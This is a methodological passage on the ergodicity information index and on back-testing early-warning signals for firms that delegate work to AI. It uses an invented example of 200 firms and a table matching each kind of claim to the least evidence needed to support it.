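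Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025), in *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, designed the ergodicity information index to measure how much information is lost when one group structure represents everybody. The structure is a network with links between related variables, drawn once for the whole population and once for each person. According to the *ergoInfo* documentation for EGAnet, the software that calculates the index, the calculation uses the algorithmic complexity of these networks, roughly the length of the shortest description that would reproduce them. A higher index means that the population network leaves out more about the individuals.

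The index has no natural threshold, so the software compares it with values from scrambled data. EGAnet's *Bootstrap Test for the Ergodicity Information Index* describes how the program randomises the links that each person shares with the population and keeps that person's other links. If the real index is significantly lower than the scrambled ones, this shows only that individuals share more with the population than chance would produce. They could still differ in links that matter for a warning, so the documentation's conclusion that the population network is sufficient to describe everyone is too strong.

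The result can also depend on the software version. EGAnet's *boot.ergoInfo*, which documents an earlier version, describes a comparison with simulated people who all have the population network, apart from random noise. In that test a significant difference is evidence against a shared structure, whereas in the later test a significantly low index is evidence for one. With little data, the earlier test would therefore tend to retain the shared structure and the later one would tend to reject it.

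Golino and colleagues found that two real datasets, one on personality and one on the brain, were not ergodic. When they sorted the participants into groups, some of the groups were ergodic. In the brain data, two of the groups corresponded to younger and older adults. A similar search might separate banks from manufacturers and justify substitution within each industry. But the search picks groups because their members look alike, so the analyst should confirm the groups on firms that were not used to find them.

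### Run the warning on past cases

Firms can share a path and a structure and still show no sign of trouble before it starts. To find out whether the warning comes before a shift, the analyst has to apply it to the histories of units that shifted and units that did not. This back-test needs the most data because it requires frequent records from before the shift and enough shifts to count.

The analyst should define the shift before looking at the signal. For AI delegation, the shift might be the first time that a firm's staff need more than a week to take over from a failed system. The analyst should also fix in advance the alarm threshold and the period in which an alarm counts, such as one to twelve months before the shift. At each past date, the calculation may use only data that existed then. If the warning takes its threshold from a snapshot of other firms, the back-test should do the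 same, because that is the substitution being tested. If the warning compares each firm with its own baseline, the baseline must come from before the alarm period.

Suppose 200 invented firms supply such records and 20 of them shift. Of these, 12 stay in business and 8 close.

| Firms | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted and survived | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Shifted and closed | 8 | 1 | 7 |
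| Did not shift | 180 | 36 | 144 |

Among the surviving firms, the alarm preceded 75% of the shifts. With the closed firms included, it preceded only 50% (10 of 20) and missed nearly all of the worst cases. Of the 46 firms with an alarm, 36 were false alarms and 10 (22%) went on to shift, compared with 10% of all firms. An alarm might therefore justify a closer look at a firm, but it would hardly justify ordering the firm to stop using AI.

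Some firms disappear without anyone finding out why. If an alarm preceded 10 of 20 known shifts and ten more firms vanished without an alarm, the share of shifts that the alarm preceded would lie between 50% (10 of 20), if none of the ten had shifted, and 33% (10 of 30), if all of them had. Reporting both figures is better than leaving those firms out.

Firms that did not shift need records as long as those that did. Suppose a monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently each time. Over five years the chance of at least one false alarm is

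1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

If the analyst watched stable firms for one year and shifting firms for five, the shifting firms would have more alarms even if the signal were worthless. In the depression research, a promising signal looked much weaker once researchers counted misses and false alarms.

The warning should also have to outperform a simpler rule, such as flagging every firm whose delegation exceeds 50%. Otherwise, a complex measure of slowing recovery might get credit for information that a single survey question already provides.

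The precision of the estimated detection rate depends more on the number of shifts than on the number of firms. With 20 independent shifts, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If all 20 happened on the day that one AI supplier failed, they would be closer to one event than to twenty. For the same reason, an analyst who tunes the warning on some firms should test it on firms with other suppliers and at later dates. Splitting the firms at random would put customers of the same failed supplier in both the tuning and test groups.

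A warning that passes a back-test has worked for particular firms, with particular AI systems, before a particular kind of shift. It may not work for systems that fail in new ways. If no unit has shifted yet, a back-test can reveal false alarms but not misses, so the rate at which the warning detects real shifts is unknown.

An alarm about one firm's collapse needs more evidence than a forecast of average delegation, which does not require all of these tests. The table lists the minimum evidence that makes each kind of claim reasonable.

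| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Firms with more experience delegate more today | One snapshot |
| Less experienced firms will reach a given level next year | Two surveys of the same firms, including those that gave up, and a smaller error than simple rival forecasts |
| Delegation speeds up at a certain stage | The same, with enough firms to measure differences between yearly gains, repeated in another year |
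| Review falls when a firm delegates more | Repeated surveys of the same firms, with separate slopes within and between firms |
| Delegation causes review to fall | Different start dates with a known, unrelated reason, and comparable firms that have not started |
| The same relationships hold in every firm | Long records of many firms, analysed one firm at a time |
| An alarm tends to precede a firm's collapse | A back-test on firms that did and did not collapse, including those that closed |
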